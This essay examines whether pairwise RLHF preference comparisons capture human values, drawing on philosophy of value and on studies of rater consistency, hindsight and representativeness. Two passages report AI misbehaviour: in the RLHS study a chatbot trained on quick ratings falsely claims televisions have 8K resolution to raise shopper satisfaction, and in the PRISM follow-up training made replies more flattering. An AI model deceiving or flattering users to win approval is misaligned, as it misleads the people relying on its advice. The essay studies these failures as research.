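Hirschman drew on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) discusses wanting to have a desire. Frankfurt was most interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to move him to act. He imagined two addicts with the same craving. One is content to be moved by it, while the other wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. Frankfurt also described a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which of them moves him.

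Frankfurt drew the distinction to explain free will, but it also helps in thinking about raters. A rater may enjoy being told he was right in a quarrel but wish he cared more about candour. If he votes for the flattering answer, he acts on a desire he rejects. Most people, though, have probably never considered whether their liking for bold headings should influence them, so their votes for headings neither express a value nor go against one.

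Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is only one more desire, and a person can be as careless about it as about the first. He held that valuing something means judging it good or worth doing. He gave the example of a losing squash player who wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet but doesn't value doing so at all. Watson also pointed out that people making decisions usually ask which course of action is best, rather than which of their desires they would like to act on.

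This brings valuing closer to what raters do. A rater asked which of two answers is better has to judge the answers and doesn't need to examine what she likes, though she may still choose the one that pleases her.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Those conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means picturing vividly and thoroughly what it would be like to have it. A rater who likes reassuring answers might picture several years of advice from an assistant that always reassures her, and then ask whether she still wants to want reassurance. A visitor who has read two answers once is far from those conditions. Lewis also accepted that different people might value different things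 under them.

Other writers idealised the preference itself. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences a person shows in his behaviour from his true preferences, which he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tested a desire by whether it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

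Tests of this kind are good at identifying votes based on mistakes. A rater who approved a confident falsehood would presumably withdraw her vote once she knew the facts. But the tests don't separate values from tastes. A rater who knows exactly how bullet points affect her can still like them, just as someone who knows everything about ice cream can still prefer vanilla.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a target of this idealised sort in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, as far as their wishes would then agree. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) group this proposal with older theories about what an ideal observer would approve, including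 one by Brandt from 1955. They object that it is far from clear how to put such abstract principles into practice.

### The argument in five steps

Critics of preference data take something from most of these writers. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A value is a standard that a person would endorse on reflection and applies across cases.
2. A pairwise comparison records one quick choice, without the reasons for it.
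3. Such choices respond to features of the answers that the chooser would not endorse as reasons.
4. Changing who does the choosing alters none of this.
5. Therefore pairwise comparisons do not measure values.

Step 1 is conceptual, so no experiment could refute it. A follower of Hirschman might still reject it because it requires endorsement rather than the argument Hirschman asked for.

Step 2 depends partly on how developers store the data. A list of prompts, winners and losers contains no reasons, even if the raters had them. Some projects, such as PRISM and Community Alignment, did collect reasons. How quickly raters choose has to be measured, and it differs between a paid evaluator with ten minutes and a passing visitor.

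Step 3 makes two claims, both empirical. The first is that choices respond to length, firmness, agreement and even the speed at which text appears, and there is good evidence for it. The second is that raters would disown these influences, and most of that evidence doesn't address it. The French site's replayed answers come closest to doing so, because a voter could hardly defend calling a text incorrect because it had appeared all at once, whereas she could easily defend preferring a longer answer. Testing the second claim properly would require asking the same people again after they have had time to think.

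Step 4 is true by definition for the recorded clicks, because a click doesn't include the rater's reasons, even when the rater is a philosopher. Finding out whether people of all backgrounds respond to the same features requires testing different groups of raters.

Even if all four steps are true, step 5 doesn't strictly follow, because comparisons might still measure values, but badly. A hot drink raises the reading on an oral thermometer, and doctors still use thermometers. To reach step 5, a critic needs another premise, such as that a method measures values only if its results show which choices came from values and which didn't. That requirement is reasonable if someone wants to infer people's values from a dataset, but it is very strict as a general rule, because a secret ballot would fail it too.

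The steps do support the more modest conclusion that collecting more votes averages out errors that differ randomly between raters, but doesn't remove errors that raters share. Suppose most raters lean towards longer answers, so that when two answers are equally good in substance, the longer one wins 56% of the time. A million votes would make the estimate of 56% more precise without bringing it closer to 50%.

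Step 1 also requires a standard to hold across cases, which only a series of choices by the same person could show. If someone voted against an answer that steered women towards nursing and against another that steered men away from it, the two votes together would be evidence of a principle. Few datasets allow that kind of check. The average early visitor to Chatbot Arena, for example, cast too few votes to reveal a standard.

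### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the fullest case that a ranking leaves out too much. They call preference a "thin" concept because it means only that one option is better than another. The ranking could be a tendency to choose one option, a liking for it, or a judgment made after weighing everything. Concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and health are "thick" because they describe a thing as well as evaluate it.

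They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several thick concepts, weighs the results against each other as far as she can, and then decides. A rater reading the two career replies might find the longer one more useful and the shorter one fairer to women, then choose the shorter one because fairness matters more here, but her vote would record only the choice.

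The missing stages matter because a reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen. If the rater rejected the longer reply because it steered women towards certain jobs, her preference applies to career advice and the treatment of men and women, but if she rejected it for being wordy, her preference applies to recipes as well. Her vote alone doesn't show how she would want the model to generalise.

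Sometimes the weighing stage produces no preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a materially secure one with no political freedom. She may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. A rater could be in the same position when comparing two replies that each recommend a different country. If the interface has no button for a tie, she must record a preference she doesn't have.

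*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that preferences mix values with impulses, passing fads, addictions and social pressure. A person who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or is giving in to other people's expectations. People who defend free speech and people who want harmful speech restricted both have reasons that the other side can challenge, but a dataset of only their rankings also makes this dispute look like a difference of taste.

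Some economists have tried to repair this by setting aside choices that people make under conditions such as addiction, and others by correcting preferences for known biases. Edelman and colleagues reply that every such repair needs a standard from outside the preferences. Someone has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions disqualify a choice. This objection is fair against Harsanyi, whose definition of true preferences depends on a state of mind "suited to rational choice" that the preferences can't define. It applies equally to the critics, because anyone who predicts that raters would withdraw their votes on reflection has to say what proper reflection is.

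They also argue that learning someone's values from comparisons requires choosing the right comparisons. To find out whether a person values integrity, you would need cases where telling the truth is unkind or keeping a promise requires sacrifice, and you have to know something about integrity to think of them. Ordinary chat prompts produce such cases only by accident, and few of InstructGPT's prompts openly raised a moral question.

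Cserne (2019) argues that scholars in law and economics have long modelled both tastes and values as preferences and costs, and that they can do this without intellectual dishonesty, though he also sees limits to the practice. An economist can describe a woman who keeps an expensive promise as preferring to keep it at that price. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a ranking can't express a value. But while you can often work out how someone would rank the options if you know her values, you can't work out her values from only some of her rankings, because many different sets of values and tastes will fit them.

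### How common is the substitution?

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and scored each one on a list of questions. By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, 90% treated values as measurable, and only 9% based values on principles.

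The sampling method makes this result more likely. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, including OpenAI's on InstructGPT and Anthropic's on its helpful and harmless assistant, and collected work that cited them. Papers that cite the founding work on learning from preferences are likely to use preferences. The collection also stopped at 2024.

Some of the scoring was also unreliable. Two annotators scored each paper. They agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined value, which is only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more often on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles (86%, or 0.47 on the same scale), but only 53% of the time on whether its account of values was thin or thick. The 82% is therefore more reliable than the 79%, but neither is a precise figure for the whole field.

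Part of the confusion comes from the word "value". Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that it is a technical term in reinforcement learning for a numerical estimate of future reward. In discussions of alignment, it usually means a moral principle. Papers on RLHF use both senses, sometimes without specifying which.

The agreement among the three critical papers is better understood as one developing line of argument than as three separate findings. Zhi-Xuan is a leading contributor to *Full-Stack Alignment*, and Smart and colleagues name *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* as one of their starting points.

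### Judging an answer as an assistant's answer

The same argument contains a partial defence of comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that raters in RLHF projects are usually judging how good an answer is of its kind, rather than reporting what they would want for themselves. A dog show judge similarly assesses a terrier as a terrier, whether or not she would like to own it. A rater who asks which reply is more helpful, honest or harmless is applying a standard for assistants, and a model can learn an approximation of that standard from her choices.

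If the rater would stand by that standard and uses it from one prompt to the next, it meets the definition of a value in step 1. Comparisons would then be an attempt to measure one narrow kind of value, and the evidence about length and confidence would show how raters misapply that standard.

The defence works better for Anthropic's and OpenAI's raters, who had instructions, than for the Arena's visitors, who had none. Some visitors surely judge answers by their idea of a good assistant, and others choose what they enjoy.

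A judgment that something is good in one way also doesn't show that it is good in other ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most saying yes. The result is a fine measure of what users would enjoy, but it doesn't show what they would think after considering the law and the stories' authors. Raters can also share a blind spot. If most of them don't notice a demeaning stereotype, a model trained on their choices will learn to treat it as harmless, even if they applied the standard sincerely.

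### Quick choices and settled values

A nurse may take only a second to reject an answer that tells a patient to double the dose of a dangerous drug. Her speed comes from years of training, and she would reach the same verdict after an hour's thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for such quick judgments in their three-stage model. People don't go through every stage each time, because learning and experience can give them habits that replace the skipped stages. An observer can still interpret such a habit in terms of the person's values.

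So a critic can't conclude that a vote was unreflective just because it was quick. This weakens step 2, but only where the rater's habits were formed on cases like the one she is judging. Many reading habits were formed on human writing, where a long, carefully organised answer took the writer some effort and so was a fair sign of care. Lambert, in *Beyond “Just Style”*, notes that longer answers can feel more thorough, helpful or even trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. That feeling is a less reliable guide now that a chat model can produce a page almost as easily as a line.

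We can't tell from a vote which sort of habit produced it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour giving more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, which seems sensible when the rater is new to the subject. Extra time would add little for the nurse, because her profession is better evidence than her response time that her quick verdict is sound.

### If reflection has no single endpoint

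Step 1 assumes that there is a fact about what a person would endorse on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give reasons to doubt this in some cases. People often change their preferences because they learn something or reason better, which is a reason to favour the later preference over the earlier one. But people's values also drift, and some people change theirs deliberately, for instance by practising an art form to learn to appreciate it. These changes don't necessarily leave a person better informed.

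Thinking about a question can also create the preference it was meant to uncover. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of psychology showing that people often form preferences as they are questioned. People like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. After choosing between two things, they tend to value the chosen one more, especially if they were unsure beforehand. A researcher who asks a rater to reconsider must choose the wording and order of the questions, and different choices might lead the rater to different considered views. David Velleman made a related objection to Brandt in 1988, arguing that the same facts can be vividly represented in more than one way, with different effects on what a person wants.

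This reply is strongest on questions such as how a woman should balance work and family. Two careful people might reflect on that for years and still disagree, and one person might have reached either view depending on whom she talked to. If so, she may have no single considered value that her vote could fail to reflect.

It applies much less to the ordinary faults in preference data. A rater who chose a reply for its web links would think less of it after finding that the links don't work, whatever the order of the questions. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on a similar distinction, since the AI system would act only where people's idealised wishes agree. And even where reflection could lead to several different views, that gives no authority to a vote cast before any reflection. At most, the critic has to show that the vote differs from every view the rater might reasonably come to hold, which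 is harder than showing that it differs from one.

### Taste and usefulness

Lambert opens his chapter with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o. One fish circles her bowl with an ocean in her heart, and the other has a three-second memory and hopes there may be a castle. The question of who is president of the United States has a right answer, but the question of which poem is better doesn't, and developers turn to human preferences for questions of the second kind.

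If a user wants a poem for her own amusement, the poem is mostly for her enjoyment, so a chatbot may take her liking for rhyme into account without her first endorsing it on reflection. Lambert makes a broader claim about prose, calling style a "never-ending source of human value" and noting that a familiar story, retold well, can become a bestseller. He also thinks style and information are so closely connected that a developer can't improve one without affecting the other.

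"Value" here means worth, so the argument doesn't show that tastes are values as step 1 defines them. It does show that recording taste isn't always a fault, which seems right when the taste belongs to the person who will read the answer. But RLHF usually trains one model on the choices of many raters and gives the result to everyone. Lambert acknowledges that not every user shares the average preference for longer answers. A taste, unlike a moral standard, gives nobody else a reason to share it. Far more PRISM participants asked for longer answers than for shorter ones, which is a reason to make longer answers the default, but not to give them to the people who asked for brevity.

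The defence also doesn't cover cases where an answer's style changes what people believe. A user who likes a firm tone loses nothing by getting it in a poem. But if a wrong answer about his medication has the same tone, he may believe the answer and act on it, and he presumably cares more about his health than about the tone.

Lambert's other reply is that RLHF doesn't need to measure values. In practice, he writes, researchers use it for "empirical alignment", meaning that they try to improve a model's performance on particular skills and don't measure how well it matches particular values. According to the summary of the chapter *The Nature of Preferences* by its publisher, Manning, RLHF works on the more tractable problems of style and performance. In his lecture on the subject, Lambert says that RLHF was originally meant to align models with human preferences, but in practice has drifted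 toward making them effective.

Someone who takes this view can accept step 5 and keep using pairwise comparisons. It would be odd to fault a method for not measuring something its users weren't trying to measure, and InstructGPT's developers disclaimed any broader notion of human values at the outset. The reply is less convincing for developers who do advertise alignment with human values.

It also assumes that developers can pursue usefulness without taking a position on values, which is doubtful. Movva and colleagues found that votes reward or penalise refusals as well as layout, and a reward model trained on those votes will learn when to refuse, whatever its developers intended. Helpfulness is also one of the thick concepts that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, because judging whether an answer helps means working out what the person is trying to achieve. A rater who believes that women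 should plan their work around a family will therefore find the longer career reply more useful, and she can vote for it while following an instruction that mentions only helpfulness.

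## Do raters give the same verdict again, and after reflection?

A rater might pick the longer of two answers to a career question on Monday and the shorter one on Friday. Her first vote may have reflected little more than her mood if nothing has happened in between. But if she has talked to a careers adviser since, Friday's vote is probably the better guide to her values. Researchers can test whether a verdict lasts by asking the same question again later, but to test the effect of reflection, they also need something in between that prompts the rater to reflect, such as advice.

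### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in interviews two years apart. On some questions, a person's first answer barely predicted the second. Answers to one of these, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, looked as though a small group held firm opinions and everyone else replied at random. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for answers from people who have no opinion on the question. People may give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

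The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). People often care about several things that bear on a choice but have no existing ranking of the options, so they construct one when asked, and the result depends on how they are asked. In experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small win over one with a low chance of a large win, then put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference still contains some information about what the person cares about.

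Comparing two AI answers on the screen is easier than judging an abstract policy, so raters may have fewer non-attitudes than Converse's respondents. But raters also judge answers on subjects they have never thought about.

### The same answer, scored twice

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in PRISM's slider ratings. They found pairs of ratings that the same participant had given on nearly identical prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 or more points out of 100. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

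Most of those 136 pairs weren't true repeats. The prompts were identical in 135 pairs, but the answers were also identical in only 65. Participants can give different scores to different answers without being inconsistent.

An appendix to the same paper reports a much higher rate, 54.9%, for 43,933 PRISM pairs that met the same similarity standard. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, and each opened with up to four answers to one prompt, so tens of thousands of pairs share a prompt but not an answer. If the larger pool includes them, many of its "inconsistencies" only show that the participant liked one answer better than another.

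The strictest test left 44 pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same, but the scores differed by between 15 and 90 points. For example, one participant scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs into four types:

| Type | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, scored 89 and 15 |
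| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers relied heavily on their judgment to sort the pairs into types. They called a pair a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind the scores, which explains why all 18 greetings and pleasantries fell into that group. Only four of the 44 pairs concerned ethical or political questions, and none of them counted as a non-attitude. A rater with no settled opinion about greetings may still have firm views on how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

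Ghafouri and colleagues also picked these pairs because the scores differed. They don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so we can't tell from the 44 pairs how common inconsistency is.

In some of the pairs, the participant may have rated both answers on the same occasion. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two new answers from the same model at each step, and the two could be identical. One of the 44 pairs is a reply to a thank-you for advice, so it must have come after the opening turn. A participant who sees two identical answers might set their sliders differently for no particular reason.

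Ratings can also change without affecting a choice. If a participant scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day, she still ranks the answers in the same order. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants, who talked to four models at once and then both rated and ranked them. The highest-rated model also ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In nearly a third of cases, then, the favourite depended on whether participants were rating or ranking, even within one sitting. Some of these disagreements probably matter little, because two of the models had very similar training and participants may have had no clear favourite.

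### Do inconsistent raters distort judgments of harm?

In PluriHarms, the second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues used, 100 people scored how harmful it would be for an AI system to help with various prompts. The dataset has no AI answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 pairs of ratings. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 35.7% of the rating pairs. But in four of the seven prompt pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt deserved a higher score than the other.

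They judged the other three pairs to be the same request in different words. In those pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to sabotage a nuclear reactor. One reactor request was about overriding control systems and ignoring alarms, and its average score was 80. The other was about maximising power while suppressing automatic shutdown, and its average score was 65. Raters without an engineering background may not have recognised the second request as sabotage, so their scores could have differed even if they had a firm opinion about sabotaging reactors.

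The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, the researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided how much the scores varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of prompts. On average, scores varied less within a theme, so most raters weren't answering at random. Raters with low ratios counted as consistent, and they rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average.

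The ratio doesn't test whether a rater would give the same score again. Scores within a theme should vary if some of its prompts are worse than others. The link between consistency and severity may also come partly from the scale's limit of 100. A strict rater might score every violence prompt between 95 and 100 and harmless prompts close to 0. His scores for violence would hardly vary, because they can't go above 100, but his scores across random sets would vary a great deal. A more lenient rater might score the same violence prompts between 30 and 100. He would count as less consistent, even if both raters would repeat every score exactly.

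The source of the 18.6% is also unclear. In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues describe drawing five raters at a time and taking their majority verdict. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 changes would be about 11%, and only the sum of the two counts would come close to 18.6%.

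The filter removes half the raters, and they tend to be the lenient ones. If filtering changes a verdict, that may be because the remaining raters are stricter, rather than because the filter removed noise. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that this filtering improves a reward model.

### Moral choices, ten times over

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people repeat pairwise choices, although the choices were between patients instead of AI answers. Participants read a short table of facts about two fictional patients and decided who should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, 82 participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices in each session. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with their positions on the screen and the order of the facts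 shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise.

Three of the six pairs were easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and the second 10, and no other fact favoured the second. Participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs. In the hard pairs, some facts favoured one patient and some favoured the other. One patient would gain slightly more years and had more elderly dependents, while the other had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. Participants made their usual choice 86% to 88% of the time on these pairs.

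These participants were far from answering at random, since someone who tossed a coin for all 20 presentations of a pair would match his more frequent choice about 59% of the time. Still, two verdicts from the same participant on the same hard pair would disagree roughly one time in five.

After each choice, participants saw a window where they could confirm it or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They still reversed some of their choices in other sessions, so confirming a choice immediately does little to show whether it will last.

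Participants changed their minds more on the pairs they found difficult and took longer to decide. This fits Slovic's account better than Converse's. The participants seem to have cared about years of life, dependents and waiting time, without having decided exactly how much each should count. Someone like this may well choose differently on different days, but if she chooses the same way 86% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula still has something real to estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this about constructed preferences, and say it can be reasonable to train on someone's choice if she makes it in three contexts out of four.

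The kidney study also shows that an unstable verdict needn't be a matter of taste. Who should receive a kidney is a moral question, and thoughtful people can waver on it because they recognise competing claims.

These results may not carry over directly to chat data. Participants could compare the hypothetical patients fact by fact, whereas a rater comparing two long answers can also miss or misread something. But two AI answers to an ordinary question may differ as plainly as the easy pairs did. Better evidence would require raters to judge the same answers again, and it is difficult to keep people in a study long enough to do that. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a later study of kidney choices, had 1,410 participants, but only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The people who stay to the end may also be unusually conscientious.

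### Changes that raters share

More votes can't remove an error that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working under strain could lead raters to share such an error. For instance, after many hours of reading about abuse and self-harm, raters might increasingly favour replies that offer immediate comfort over those that gently move towards practical help.

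Suppose rested raters split evenly between two such replies, a fifth of the votes come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply by 15 percentage points. That reply's share of all votes then rises by 0.2 × 15, or 3 points, to 53%, and the reward gap rises from zero to 0.12.

Shared conditions can also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters who each judge one item and work in groups of 200. If the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, the 1,000 judgments carry about as much information as 48 independent ones.

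All of these numbers are hypothetical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on preference raters, and the evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They propose checking whether raters' choices drift during a shift or after a run of distressing prompts. This would require timestamps and a way to tell raters apart, and public datasets often lack one or both.

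### The same wishes after 22 months

People's general wishes for AI seem more stable than their scores for single answers. In 2023, PRISM participants each wrote two to five sentences about how they wanted an AI model to behave. In September 2025, about 22 months later, Kirk and colleagues showed the 530 returning participants what they had written and asked whether it still reflected their preferences. Of these, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed, although the share who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

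However, participants saw their old statement before they answered. Agreeing with your own statement is easy, especially if it says that answers should be accurate and polite, and people like to appear consistent. If Kirk and colleagues had asked them to write a new statement first, the two versions might have differed more. Also, only about a third of the original 1,500 people returned.

Participants could edit their statements, and 46.8% did. The average change was 121 characters, about the length of a sentence, though Kirk and colleagues call the edits small. Some edits may have added detail without changing anyone's mind. The researchers used a language model to extract individual wishes from the statements. Only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

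Lasting agreement with a broad principle also doesn't show that someone's votes follow it. The earlier analysis of PRISM found only a modest link between what participants said mattered to them and which answers they scored highly. A participant could want accurate answers in both 2023 and 2025 and still believe a confidently stated mistake each time.

### After acting on the answer

Later information can expose that sort of mistake. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer soon after they get it and again once they may have acted on it. If a user asks for travel advice and later opens an email with similar content, such as a booking confirmation, the extension shows the old answer and asks whether the user would now rate it differently.

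Eight people used the extension for two weeks. They rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. Most of the recorded conversations were about homework.

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

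The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real change. Only the result for trust falls below the usual limit of 0.05, and barely. With five qualities tested, one such result could easily be due to chance.

The p-value for clarity seems surprisingly high, since 29 falls and no rises would be overwhelming evidence if each rating were independent. The test probably treated each participant as one observation, which would be sensible because one disappointed person can give many lower ratings. If so, the evidence comes from eight people rather than 71 conversations.

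There was no comparison group either. Some ratings might have fallen because the first ones were unusually high, or because the question prompted people to reconsider. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also mention hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that you could have predicted it.

The interviews are more informative about what changed people's minds. One participant told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. She lowered her rating because she had been wrong about a fact. Her values hadn't changed, since she wanted correct information both times. Another participant raised his ratings after reading several papers on the subject.

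The repeated questions made one participant notice how affirming the chatbot tended to be, and she decided to take its praise less seriously. This kind of evidence would support the case against preference data, because an affirming manner often wins votes and she became less willing to rely on it. But she is one person in a small study, and she didn't say that she would have chosen a blunter answer.

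BITE users rated one answer at a time, without another to compare it with. A person may lose trust in an answer and still think it was better than the alternative.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did use comparisons, and tested what happens when the judge learns the outcome before choosing. In their main task, a simulated shopper asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of prices and features, but the shopper can't. If the shopper needs an 8K television and the cheapest one costs $600, buying it scores 1. Buying an 8K television for $800 scores 600/800, or 0.75. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a television without 8K scores −1.

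A large language model played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations. When it judged them straight away, training on its choices kept raising the chatbot's satisfaction rating, while the average purchase score, which measured usefulness, fell below zero. In one case, the trained chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the model first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television met the shopper's need, both scores rose.

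Liang and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a shopper who rates the advice immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot's claims affect that guess, so training can reward the chatbot for raising false hopes. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the products. Both versions of the training used pairwise comparisons, so the problem came from what the judge knew at the time rather than from comparing answers.

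A language model was the judge during training, so we can't infer from the result how often human raters would make the same mistake. In an online study by Liang and colleagues, human participants made better purchases and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained on hindsight. But the task had a clear outcome that shoppers already cared about. With hindsight, they learned whether the television had 8K resolution, but were never led to ask whether 8K was worth wanting. Many chatbot conversations have no such outcome. For example, someone who follows flattering advice about a quarrel may never learn how the other person felt.

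### When thinking makes a choice worse

Reflection can mean learning new facts or analysing your reasons, and there is evidence that analysing reasons can make judgements worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The ratings of students who just rated the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who wrote reasons. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons for choosing college courses also made choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

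Wilson and Schooler suggest that people asked for reasons list whatever is easy to put into words, then adjust their judgment to fit the list. Raters who have to justify their votes on AI answers might do the same. They can more easily say that an answer has clear headings than explain what makes a paragraph wise, so asking for reasons could make formatting count for more.

A critic could reply that if liking a jam is a matter of taste, students' preferences are no worse for differing from those of experts. *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson and colleagues, 1993) reports a later experiment that avoids this objection by using people's own later views. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who first analysed their reasons tended to choose a different sort of poster. Three weeks later, they were less happy with it than students who had chosen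 without analysing their reasons.

The harm from giving reasons seems to depend on the task. In *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (2000), McMackin and Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating facts. This suggests that asking raters to think harder would help most when the answers differ in accuracy, and might make their votes worse when the answers differ mainly in tone or literary quality.

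These experiments weaken the idea that a slower verdict is always more authentic. They aren't evidence against hindsight or fact-checking, because students in the jam study learned nothing new about the jam while they wrote. The students who regretted their posters also eventually reached a considered view, by living with them for three weeks.

### Stable tastes

Stability rules out moods and some careless mistakes as explanations for a verdict, but not lasting tastes or biases. A rater who always picks the longer of two equally good answers will look highly consistent when shown the same pairs again. Filtering out inconsistent raters would keep that rater, and might remove someone who keeps changing his mind about a hard moral question.

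The PRISM follow-up contains a likely example of a lasting taste. Kirk and colleagues trained a model on the pooled ratings that participants had given in 2023. In 2025, returning participants chose among opening replies from this model, the same model without that training, and two others. They chose the trained model's reply 28.5% of the time and the untrained model's 22.0% of the time, and they still preferred the trained model after a longer conversation. The 2023 ratings therefore reflected something that lasted through 22 months of growing experience with AI.

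Much of what they captured seems to have been a preference for longer replies. The trained model's first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the untrained model, and its advantage shrank considerably when Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. According to an AI grader, training also made the model's replies more sycophantic, by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants rated sycophantic replies higher even when length was equal.

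Many participants would probably not mind learning that they prefer fuller answers, but they might be less comfortable learning that flattery had raised a model's score. None of these studies told people what had influenced their choice between two AI answers and then asked them to choose again.

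## Would a more representative pool of raters record values?

Returning PRISM participants still preferred the wordier model 22 months after their ratings had shaped it. If only the kind of people who join online studies liked fuller answers, a company could remove this taste from its ratings by recruiting more widely. But if nearly everyone likes them, the new raters will share the taste even if they disagree about other things.

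### A shared taste in a divided pool

Suppose answers A and B take opposite sides on how a woman should balance work and family. Each rater's score gap is A's score minus B's. Holding A's position adds 1 to the gap, and holding B's subtracts 1. Every rater also likes polish, meaning a full and tidy layout, which adds 0.4 to the score of whichever answer has it. These numbers are invented, but 0.4 isn't unreasonably large, since Arena's first style control gave one unit of extra length a weight of 0.249.

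If A is polished, raters who share its position have a gap of 1.4 and, under the Bradley-Terry formula, choose it 80.2% of the time. Raters on the other side have a gap of −0.6 and choose it 35.4% of the time. An evenly split pool chooses A 57.8% of the time, the average of the two, so it appears to favour A's position even though it has no majority view.

| Raters who hold A's position | Polished answer | A's share of votes |
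|---|---|---|
| 50% | Neither | 50.0% |
| 50% | A | 57.8% |
| 60% | Neither | 54.6% |
| 60% | B | 46.7% |
| 67.5% | B | 50.0% |
| 75% | B | 53.4% |

When 60% of raters agree with answer A but answer B is more polished, A loses. A perfectly representative sample of a country where 60% of people agree with A would give the same result, because everyone in the country likes polish. About 67.5% of raters would have to agree with A to overcome B's polish.

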